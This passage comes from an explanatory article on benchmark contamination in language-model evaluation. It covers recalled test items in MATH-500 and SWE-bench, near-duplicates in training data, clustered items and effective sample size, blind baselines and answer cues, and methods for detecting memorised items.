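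These figures estimate the share of items Qwen recalled, not the gain in its score, because it could have solved many of them anyway. If its accuracy on unseen problems of the same difficulty were 60%, recalling 54.6% of the test would add about 22 points. Wu and colleagues did not measure that accuracy, so the real gain may be quite different.

Earlier studies had found that reinforcement learning with random rewards improved Qwen models' scores on MATH-500 but helped Llama models little or not at all. Perhaps the training helped Qwen to retrieve memorised answers, or perhaps Qwen was so good at maths that almost any further training helped. To decide between these explanations, Wu and colleagues wrote an item generator, a program that in this case produced random arithmetic problems with 1 to 20 steps, which no model could have seen. On these problems, Qwen improved steadily with correct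 rewards but not with random or wrong ones, which favours the memory explanation.

This control is imperfect because the generated problems are not only new but also unlike those in MATH-500. They are pure arithmetic with long decimal answers, and Wu and colleagues had to give partial credit for near misses. Much of the improvement on MATH-500 also came from Qwen learning to handle the prompt format. Before the extra training, Qwen had already scored about as well without the usual chat format as it did afterwards. There is very strong evidence that Qwen had memorised MATH-500, but weaker evidence that memory alone explains the success of random rewards. Either way, a contaminated benchmark can mislead researchers about training methods as well as about models.

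### Recall on SWE-bench

Contamination has caused the most trouble in tests of programming. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real bugs reported in public software projects, and the projects' own fixes are public too. For a long time, AI developers' standard measure was SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that human experts had checked.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why, in February 2026, the company stopped reporting results on this selection, which it had created. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task in a range of ways, for up to 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

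OpenAI also reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned. Such a name is close to a random answer key, because a skilled programmer cannot work it out, but a model that has memorised the original fix can supply it. The flawed tasks make up at least 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had memorised none of the fixes would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The best published score was 80.9%.

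GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required and correctly dated it to around version 4.1 of Django, the software the task came from. If the model solved all 31 tasks from memory, recall would have raised its score by 6.2 points.

OpenAI concluded that further gains on the benchmark mostly reflect exposure during training. It showed that models had memorised tasks but did not measure how much this raised their scores. Evidence of recall also needs a baseline, because models can guess a lot from a bug report. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites Liang et al. (2025), a different team from the one that tested DeepSeek-OCR. In that team's tests, models named the file that needed fixing up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% of the time for projects outside the benchmark.

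Chen, Yang and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect on scores in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (September 2026), which tested models on disguised versions of the SWE-bench Verified projects. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug, then checked that the disguised program worked as before and still contained the bug. The last column of the table applies the formula for m to their results, assuming that recall explains the whole fall in scores.

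| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Fall (points) | Implied share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 13% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 18% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | 25% |

The figures for Gemini come from the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, so they probably overstate its fall on the full benchmark. DeepSeek fell the least but has a higher implied share than either GPT model, because recall adds fewer points when a model's score is already high. In a separate exercise, human experts showed the models the bug reports piece by piece, without giving them access to the code. Every model recalled part of the actual fix or its tests for more than 18% of the tasks. This is close to the implied shares, although the agreement may be partly luck.

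Renaming alone lowered the scores of the three models tested this way by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the bug report lowered them by at most 2. Part of the drop from renaming may be because the new names make the code harder to understand. In one example, "QuerySet" becomes "LedgerSuite", which describes the code's function less well. Familiarity with Django is also a real advantage, and a human programmer could have it without having seen the fix.

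To check whether the disguise made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with the disguise and the same number without it. But a fall of the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The 6 to 14 points are therefore best read as an upper estimate of what these models gained from remembering particular tasks.

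Models also needed fewer actions when they could recall the project. DeepSeek took about 46 actions per task on the original projects and 100 on the disguised ones, mostly because it had to search for the right place in the code. For one Django bug, a model took 37 actions in the original project and 217 in the disguised one to reach the same fix. This difference doesn't show up in a test that reports only the share of tasks solved.

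Remembering the original code does not always help a model pass. *E2E-SWE*, published in September 2026, required models to build 186 complete programs from written specifications. The programs were already public, but the specifications and tests were new. To detect copying, the benchmark measured the share of 12-token sequences in a model's code that also occurred in the original. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 shared more than half of these sequences with the original on 24 to 30 tasks each, while eight of the 13 models never did so.

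On the tasks with heavy overlap, Fable 5's success rate was 0.6 points lower than on the others, Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher and Opus 5's was 9.6 points higher. Even if memory caused the whole difference for Opus 5, it would have raised the model's overall score by only about 1.3 points, because 25 of the 186 tasks had heavy overlap. Writing new tests for old software seems to remove much of the benefit of having seen the software, though with so few tasks the differences could be due to chance.

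### Near-equivalents in the training data

So far, a memorised item has meant one that the model saw in close to its published form. Training data can also contain different items that need the same solution, which Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call soft contamination in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched the fully public training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that would teach a model how to solve a benchmark problem. In 1% of the pretraining data and all the data from later stages, they found at least one such item for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a competitive programming benchmark, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. The filters that developers normally use to remove test items would have caught at most 6.5% of the items they found.

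To measure how much equivalents of test items in the training data raise scores, researchers trained models on equivalents of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form, and tested them on both halves. In the most realistic version, each item in the first half had four equivalents among 10,000 training examples. Compared with models trained on clean data, three small models trained this way scored 13 to 17 points higher on the half with equivalents and 10 to 11 points higher on the other half.

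The gain on the other half does not fit the mixture formula. These models had learned to handle this type of puzzle without memorising the items in that half, which raises a instead of m. A newly written twin like GSM1k would not reveal such a gain, because a model would do equally well on both tests.

Whether this counts as inflation depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. If MuSR is meant to measure reasoning in general, a gain limited to MuSR is misleading. Olmo 3's accuracy on TrueDetective, a related benchmark, stayed flat, but it was barely better than chance, so Spiesberger and colleagues rightly treat this as weak evidence. The MBPP result looks more like ordinary learning. Training on equivalents of MBPP exercises also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%. A typical MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, which most people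 would expect a programming course to include.

The "realistic" dose is also open to question. Spiesberger and colleagues took the rate of four in 10,000 from MBPP, whose elementary exercises are common in any collection of code, and applied it to MuSR, for which they had found no equivalents. The models also made ten passes through the data. Olmo 3 showed no difference on the other half after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse. The experiment shows what could happen if puzzles like those in MuSR became as common as basic programming exercises, not that existing MuSR scores are 10 points too high.

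Rewording an item is not a reliable way to remove the effect of memory either. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 families of programming tasks whose answers depended on an invented fact. Singh trained two copies of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the families, so for every task one copy had seen the fact and the other had not. Each task offered four options and no clue to the right one, and the copies that had not seen the fact scored about 25%, as expected from guessing. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points on the original tasks, by 3.2 to 10.3 points on reworded tasks, and by 2.8 to 5.6 points when the structure of the data or the code was changed. The size of these effects depends on Singh's training settings, but the design leaves little doubt that exposure caused them.

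### How models forget test items

A model that trained on a test item may no longer benefit from it. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues trained small language models from scratch and inserted benchmark questions into their training data. The largest model, with 1.6 billion parameters, scored 52% on questions it had not seen, 68% on those it had seen four times and 95% on those it had seen 144 times.

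That model had trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount recommended under the Chinchilla scaling law. Developers now often use more than ten times as much data, and the advantage can disappear with longer training. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions early in the training of a 124-million-parameter model, then continued with clean data for five times the Chinchilla amount. By the end, the model had no advantage even on questions it had seen 144 times. They also inserted questions four times into the training data of a larger, partly trained model, OLMo-7B. Its accuracy on them rose by 17 points on average, but after a further 13% of the remaining training, 87% of this gain was gone, leaving about 2 points.

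These experiments are good evidence that a stray copy of a test on one web page, read early in a long training run, does little harm. Popular benchmarks are different, because copies can turn up at any point in the training data, and Bordt and colleagues found that models remember examples best when they recur throughout training. Contamination can also happen near the end of training, when the model has little time left to forget it. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, a mistake its developers have since corrected. Qwen's developers trained their models on trillions of tokens, far more than five times the Chinchilla amount for a model with 7 billion parameters, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B could still complete half of MATH-500.

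### Rankings and newly set competitions

Many readers of a benchmark only want to know which model is better. If every model recalls the same share of the items, all the scores rise but the order stays the same, and it changes only when the shares differ enough. A model with a true accuracy of 60% that recalls a quarter of the items will score higher than one with a true accuracy of 65% that recalls none. Compression can likewise make a slow network link test faster than a fast one.

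Memorised items seem to have rarely changed the rankings of older public models. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 models, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, on the original and paraphrased items of four benchmarks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. Models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose behaved differently, and one dropped 17 places on GSM8K when tested on the paraphrased items.

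Paraphrasing can also change an item's difficulty. On HellaSwag, a benchmark where models choose the best ending for a text, uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrased items, a drop as large as that of the deliberately contaminated models. Without a correction, almost every model would have looked contaminated. Xiao and Cheng subtracted a Llama 2 model's drop from every other model's. The typical difference was then zero, and the largest was 16.4 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K.

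Their study is more convincing about rankings than about the size of the inflation. The subtraction also removes anything that Llama 2 had memorised, and Singh's results show that some of the benefit of exposure remains when items are paraphrased. The ranking held up almost as well, with a correlation of 0.972, when Xiao and Cheng used newly written items. This may not hold for current models, which can differ a lot in what they recall, as the code overlap in *E2E-SWE* shows.

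Replacing a contaminated benchmark does not necessarily give a cleaner comparison. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor to SWE-bench Verified and found that models recalled less of it, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. A model may therefore score lower on the successor because it can rely less on memorised answers, or because some of the tasks are impossible to pass.

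Newly set competitions avoid the problem of old items. *MathArena* (2025) tests models on maths contests as soon as the problems come out. It found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024, the contest from which Qwen had completed a fifth of the problems. But the best models also did well on newer and harder contests. On the proof problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the top models in *MathArena* scored just under 40%. The journalist Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that unreleased systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI earned 35 of 42 points that year.

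In July 2026, systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote) scored full marks on that year's IMO. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that only seven of the 666 contestants did the same. The companies received the problems after the contestants sat the exam, so the systems could not have trained on them. Similar problems in the training data may have helped, but the organisers check that their problems are original, and strong contestants also prepare with old papers. Scores rose from 35 points to full marks within a year entirely on new problems, so the rise cannot have come from memorised items.

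## What do repetitive items and answer cues do to a score?

Even a test made entirely of new problems can give a misleading score if its items repeat one another or give away their answers. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 varied items. If the tester adds 100 near-copies of one item, the score rises to 80% if the model can solve that item and falls to 30% if it can't. Adding nine near-copies of every item would leave the score at 60%, but the test would appear to have 1,000 independent observations when it has about 100. A model that can use answer cues gets items right that it would otherwise get wrong, so its score rises.

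### Effective sample size

A score depends partly on which items the tester happened to pick. The standard error measures this uncertainty. For a model that gets a share p of n independent items right, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A model that scores 70% on 1,000 independent items has a standard error of 1.4 points. In about 95% of such tests, the model's accuracy on all items of that kind is within two standard errors of its score.

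Many benchmarks draw their items in clusters, such as several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Let c be the number of items per cluster and ρ the correlation between a model's results on two items from the same cluster. Each item then shares some of its luck with c − 1 others, which multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + (c − 1)ρ. The test is only as precise as one with fewer, independent items:

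effective sample size = n / (1 + (c − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, all n items count in full, and if ρ is 1, each cluster counts as one item. With 1,000 items in clusters of ten and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,000/5.5, or about 182. The standard error of the 70% score grows to 3.4 points, and its 95% interval widens from 67–73% to 63–77%. Writing more items for the same 100 clusters would hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed 200. With 100 items in each cluster, it would be 198. Adding another 100 clusters of ten would double the effective sample size from 182 to 364.

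*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general formula that works for clusters of any size and estimates the correlations from the scores. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each passage, and MGSM repeats the same maths problems in ten languages. In results from Anthropic's models, accounting for clustering tripled the standard error on DROP. The last column of the table is the number of items divided by the square of the ratio of the clustered to the unclustered standard error.

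| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

RACE-H has barely a third as many items as DROP but gives nearly three times as much independent evidence.

The correction can change whether one model appears to be better than another. In a hypothetical example from Miller, one model leads another by 2.7 points on MGSM. If the 2,500 items were independent, the lead would be just over two standard errors, which researchers usually accept as a real difference. After correcting for clustering, the 95% interval runs from a lead of 6.1 points to a deficit of 0.7.

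Some repetition is useful, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) notes that testers may want redundant items to reduce variance. A model often answers the same question differently from one attempt to the next, and near-copies average out this randomness much as repeated attempts do. In an example where difficulty is spread evenly, Miller calculates that asking every question twice cuts the variance by a third. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds in this example, because repeats give no information about other items.

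### What small subsets can predict

If a benchmark is highly redundant, a small selection of its items should predict the full score. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, tested this on several benchmarks, including MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates ability and item difficulty together. In their version, the probability that a model gets an item right is

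1 / (1 + e^(β − α·θ))

Here θ describes the model's abilities, α describes which abilities the item requires, and β is the item's difficulty. They estimated these numbers from the results of models already tested on every item. They then grouped similar items and chose one to represent each group. A new model answered only the chosen items, and the formula predicted its results on the rest. With 100 items, the estimates for new models were within 2 points of their full MMLU scores on average.

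Even if all 14,000 MMLU items were independent, a model's score on 100 random ones would be within about 4 points of its full score on average. A random sample would need roughly 400 items to bring the error down to 2 points, so the method cut the number of items needed by a factor of about four. The rest of the reduction comes from accepting a less precise score, so it doesn't mean that 99% of MMLU is redundant.

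*metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) used results from more than 5,000 models to select less than 3% of the 28,632 items in six benchmarks. The selected items reproduced the total score with a typical error of 0.58 points, about a third of the error we would expect from a random sample of that size.

These methods may not need to select items carefully. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with 50 items per model. One of the best methods drew items at random and used older models' results to learn how scores on those items relate to the full score. It reduced the error by 37% compared with a plain average of random items, while the *tinyBenchmarks* method reduced it by 30%. When the new models were better than all the older ones, most methods did no better than the plain average.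 Much of the redundancy therefore depends on new models behaving like old ones. This is least certain for models that outperform all earlier ones, which are the models testers most want to measure.

Small subsets also don't separate similar models well. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* found that no method could consistently rank two models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with only ten items. Ranking fairly similar models often took 250 items, and at that size random selection worked about as well as the special selection methods.

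### Overlapping items or one broad ability?

Results on one item can predict results on another because the items overlap in content, like 4,817 × 362 and 362 × 4,817, or because both depend on a broad ability. In the second case, strong models tend to pass both items and weak models tend to fail both.

Overlap can't explain most of the agreement between whole benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They merged different versions of the same benchmark so that near-duplicates would not drive the result. Two numbers per model still explained over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks those models had in common. Scores on five benchmarks predicted a model's other scores with a median error of 3.9 points. The five included graduate-level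 science questions, competitive programming and Chollet's grid puzzles, which have almost no content in common.

Other studies also find one dominant factor, a single weighted combination of scores that accounts for most of the differences between models. Such a factor explained 79.4% of the variance in *One Capability or Many?* (2026) and 90% in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which covered five benchmarks and 19 models. The typical figure for human intelligence tests is 40–60%.

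These percentages depend on which models the researchers compare. Differences in model size can make scores on separate skills rise together, just as reading and running speed both improve with age among children aged 5 to 15. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found a correlation of about 0.5 between MATH, a set of maths problems, and the reasoning puzzles in MuSR across 4,576 models. In a selected group of 188 models it was −0.64, and they attribute the reversal to model size. The dominant factor may therefore partly reflect larger models' improvement at nearly everything. It also leaves some differences unexplained. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) cites an analysis whose second factor was strong coding combined with weak vision and maths, a profile common among Claude models.

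The distinction matters for error bars because a model tends to get overlapping items right or wrong together, which reduces the effective sample size. A broad ability makes results on different items correlate across models, but any one model's results can still be as independent as two tosses of the same biased coin. To tell the two causes apart, a tester can compare models with about the same total score. If results on two items still correlate among these models, the items probably overlap. A benchmark may be worth running even if other benchmarks can predict its score because, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out, it can show where a model fails.

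Agreement between benchmarks does distort averages that are supposed to cover many abilities. Sha and Zhao measure the breadth of a set of scores by its effective dimensionality. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the shares of the variance explained by successive independent factors, it is

effective dimensionality = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

This measure equals 1 if one factor explains everything and 6 if six factors matter equally. For the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, it was 1.7. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.96, so a plain average counted almost the same ranking twice. The model with the highest average was 441st on MATH, and choosing the weights at random changed the winner 38% of the time. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) warns of the same double counting. A low value is not a problem for a test of one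 skill. MATH had a value of 1.3, which suggests its parts all measure much the same thing.

### Blind baselines

The usual check for answer cues is a blind baseline, in which the tester removes a part of the item that the model should need and checks whether the model still does better than guessing. The reading tests that replaced words with random letters did the reverse, keeping the image and removing the helpful context.

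Blind baselines became well known in 2018 through tests of inference, such as SNLI. Paid workers wrote each second sentence in SNLI to fit a given label after seeing the first sentence, and this left hints about the label in their wording. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, report that a 2018 system that saw only the second sentence beat always guessing the most frequent label by 35 percentage points. In their own test, the language model RoBERTa got 70% right from the second sentence alone and 91% from both.

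The formulas for memorised items also work for cues. If a model guesses whenever it has no cue, the share of items it can answer from cues is (b − g)/(1 − g), where b is its blind score and g is the score from guessing. With three equally common labels, g is 33%, so the share is 55% for RoBERTa. If two models with true accuracies of 60% and 80% both answered that share of the items from cues, they would score 82% and 91%. The gap between them would shrink from 20 points to 9, much as compressible data hid the differences between SandForce drives.

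### Answering from the options alone

The options in a multiple-choice test can contain cues to the answer. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models the options without the question, using items from MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC (here a set of school science questions, not Chollet's puzzles). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than it would have by always choosing the most frequent answer. The largest gain was 33 points, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, where it got 58.5% right. People had written HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model had written the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed the answers.

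The researchers tested whether the models had memorised the answers by restoring the question and putting the correct answer in all four positions. Only a model that remembered the letter could then choose correctly, and none did much better than the baseline. This makes memorised letters an unlikely explanation, but a model could still have recognised the text of the right answer among the usual options. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse when they had to judge each option separately, which suggests that comparing the options helped them.

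Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test with 12 newer models. GPT-5 got 55.7% of the ARC items right without seeing the questions. The researchers also classified 180 samples of written reasoning from three models, and some of the reasoning was shallow. One question asked whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the options. It chose the engine, which was correct, because the other three belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly picked the bottle.

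More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated false options or tried to work out the missing question. When they tried to reconstruct an ARC question, their version matched the original 83% of the time if they answered correctly and 9% of the time if they didn't. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but these samples passed three standard checks.

A model can still use its knowledge in a blind test, which removes part of the item. If it picks the only true statement out of four, it may be using the knowledge the test is meant to measure. A high options-only score is therefore less worrying in a test of knowledge than in a test of whether a model can understand a passage or an image.

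### Image questions without the image

Models often do well on image benchmarks without the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks. Without any images, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average.

That ratio exaggerates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese-language benchmark, reports the figures needed to correct for them. The models it tested averaged 51.5% without the visual evidence, 21.3 points less than with it, so they kept 71% of their accuracy. Guessing would have scored 25.9%, so they kept only 55% of their lead over guessing, which is still a large share for questions that are supposed to require an image.

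The wording of the prompt also affects a blind score. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse when told the image was missing and asked to guess. When the prompt didn't mention this, the models often described an image that did not exist and based their answers on it. A tester who only asks for guesses may therefore underestimate how well a model can score without the image.

A model can answer questions blind, without the image or video, by using general knowledge or patterns peculiar to the test. To separate the two, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, trained a text-only model on the questions and answers in four fifths of a benchmark, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth. On VSI-Bench, which asks about distances, sizes and numbers of objects in videos, this training raised the blind score from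 24.7 to 42.7. The answer to more than half of the counting questions was "2". On MMMU, a test that draws heavily on academic knowledge, training made almost no difference, although GPT-4o got 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions right without the image, probably mostly from what it already knew.

An ordinary blind test would have missed the problem in VSI-Bench, because the untrained model scored 25.5 on its multiple-choice questions, no better than chance on a four-option test. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) reports a similar problem in SNLI, where adding just the last noun of the first sentence let a model solve 15% of the items that it couldn't solve from the second sentence alone. A person would learn almost nothing useful from that noun. In an extreme case, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public training questions of a chest X-ray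 benchmark. On the held-out test, it beat all the leading AI models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

Removing the worst questions helps, but it also changes the mix of questions in the test. Brown and colleagues removed 54% of VSI-Bench with hand-written filters. For a video model trained on similar questions, the score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0 and the score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap between them grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap unchanged. However, the filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2% of the easy ones, so the researchers released the filtered set as a separate test.

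Some recent benchmarks pass the ordinary blind test. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 522 visual tasks three times each without the images or videos. It passed 67 at least once but only four all three times, so its passes were mostly lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers.

### Did the model use the cue?

A high blind score shows that a model can answer from cues alone, but the model may not do so when it sees the whole item. RoBERTa scored 91% on SNLI. If it used cues whenever it could, it answered 55% of the items correctly from cues and got 80% of the rest right. If it ignored the cues, its true accuracy was 91%. The cues therefore added between 0 and 11 points, assuming that items with cues are as hard as the others.

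Srikanth and Rudinger tested this directly. They chose SNLI items that a blind model or a simple word-based model had got right, and rewrote only the first sentence so that a different label became correct. Any cue in the unchanged second sentence now pointed to the wrong answer. In one item, the second sentence said that a girl was riding her ox in a desert, and they changed her location in the first sentence from a green field to the Sahara.

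A model that relied on the cue would have got nearly all of these items wrong. RoBERTa, which had trained on the original dataset with all its cues, averaged 73% accuracy across the six types of label change, so it must have used the first sentence most of the time. Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% when the label changed from "neutral" to "follows from the first sentence". The cue may still have caused some of the errors, or the rewritten items may have been harder.

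The same idea would work for images. A tester could ask one question about two pictures that require different answers, and give credit only if both answers are right. A model that answers from the question alone would give the same answer both times, so it would get no credit.

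## How can a tester tell whether a model already knows an item?

Memorisation, unlike an answer cue, isn't visible in the item, so a tester has to examine the training data or the model. A memorised item is compressible for the particular model that memorised it, which means that model needs few bits to specify it. A low bit count proves little by itself, since a good model can also predict easy or repetitive text in few bits. The tester needs an estimate of how many bits a similar model would need if it had never seen the item, and the methods differ mainly in where they get this estimate.

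Researchers often measure a method's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that a text from the training data gets a higher score than a text from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### Searching the training data

A tester who has the training data can search it for the item. The usual method, overlap search, looks for a run of words or characters that the item shares with a training document. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. A match shows that the training data would help to compress the item, much as gzip shortens a file by replacing repeated text with a pointer to an earlier copy. Finding no match shows much less, because the search misses reworded versions of the item.

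Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that paraphrasing or translating an item is enough to get it past such filters. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) note in *Benchmark Contamination* that a 13-billion-parameter model trained on rephrased items performed at GPT-4's level. Yang and colleagues also used a language model to look for overlaps, and found them between public pretraining sets and 8–18% of HumanEval. They found overlaps in synthetic text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 too, so training on such text can contaminate a model even if its developers never download the benchmark.

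To find training texts equivalent to benchmark items, Spiesberger and colleagues represented each text as a vector, picked the training texts closest to each item, and had a language model judge whether the two were equivalent. On pairs that people had labelled, the judge wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-equivalent pairs but missed up to 30.4% of one type of equivalent pair. The team then ran all the published filters they could reproduce, plus some standard ones, on the equivalents they had found. Together the filters removed 10.87% of the equivalents for CodeForces and 0.57% for MBPP.

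*SoftMatcha 2* (2026), a search tool for very large collections of text, also accepts near matches. It flagged 36 benchmark items that an exact search had missed. But a looser search makes it harder to separate contamination from ordinary learning. One of the flagged items, for example, is about the difference between direct and alternating current, which any physics textbook explains.

Exact search has false positives too. The reading test SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) point out in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* that a search can find those passages in the training data even if the questions were never there.

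### Completing a truncated item

A tester who doesn't have the training data can use a completion test, like the one in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B finished more than half of the MATH-500 problems. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) describe the standard version in *How much more extraction risk do we find*. The model receives 50 tokens, continues with the most probable token at every step, and passes only if its next 50 tokens match the original exactly. At 3 bits per token, 50 tokens of ordinary text take 150 bits to encode, so a match is very unlikely unless the model has seen the text.

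Formulaic text is far easier to predict, even when a model hasn't seen it before, so the tester also needs new items as a control. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used a variant in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had to reconstruct a hidden part of each item. The models succeeded much less often on newly generated items than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some of the new ones correctly, perhaps because the answer options followed a pattern.

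A failed completion is weak evidence that the model has not memorised the text. Cooper and colleagues find considerably more memorised text when they also count near-copies. The result also depends on the prompt. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, GPT-2 produced the first 25 digits of π when prompted with "3.14159" and the first 799 when prompted with "pi is 3.14159".

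A successful completion is much more convincing. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested recent base models, which have only been pretrained, on 20 benchmarks. Some models reproduced complete questions and their reference answers. When the researchers gave no credit for these items, some scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

### Loss, Min-K% and zlib

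A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can look for weaker signs of memorisation, starting with a low loss on the item. But predictable text can also have a low loss. As Carlini, Liu and colleagues note in *The Secret Sharer* (2018), any decent model of English should assign a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase appeared in its training data.

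Min-K% averages the surprisal (negative log probability) of only the least probable K% of the tokens. The idea is that unfamiliar text usually contains a few improbable tokens, such as names or numbers, while memorised text does not. Suppose two ten-token sentences each have a total surprisal of 24 bits. In the first, every token has 2.4 bits. In the second, eight tokens have 1 bit each and two have 8. Their losses are equal, but with K = 20 the first scores 2.4 bits and the second 8, so the first looks more like memorised text.

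Another correction uses zlib, a compression library that uses the same algorithm as gzip. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had GPT-2 generate 200,000 texts and looked for passages copied from its training data. Many of the texts with the lowest perplexity were just repetitive, such as "I love you" over and over, so the researchers compared the model's code length for each text with the text's size after zlib compression. The figures in this table are invented but realistic for texts of 256 tokens.

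| Text | Cost to the model (bits) | Size with zlib (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised software licence | 50 | 5,000 | 0.01 |
| One short phrase repeated | 50 | 200 | 0.25 |
| New article | 770 | 5,000 | 0.15 |

Loss can't separate the first two texts, but the ratio can, because zlib compresses repetition well but contains no copy of the licence. In the GPT-2 experiment, the researchers inspected 100 of the top-ranked texts for each method and searched the web for their sources, and OpenAI checked the texts against the training data. Ranking by perplexity alone found 9 memorised texts out of 100, while ranking by the zlib ratio found 59. When GPT-2 started from snippets of web pages, the figures were 39 and 67.

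The ratio corrects only for patterns that zlib can find. A language model also predicts text from its meaning, so a predictable text with little literal repetition can still look memorised. Replacing zlib with a smaller language model gave fewer hits (41 and 58), but they were rarer and included 13 random-looking strings, compared with one for zlib.

### The order of the items

Oren and colleagues avoid the problem of predictable text by comparing a benchmark with itself. If the order of the items is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to give the published order a higher probability than any other. A model that has trained on the file may have learned which item follows which. The basic test has three steps:

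1. Join the items in their published order and calculate the probability that the model gives to the whole text.
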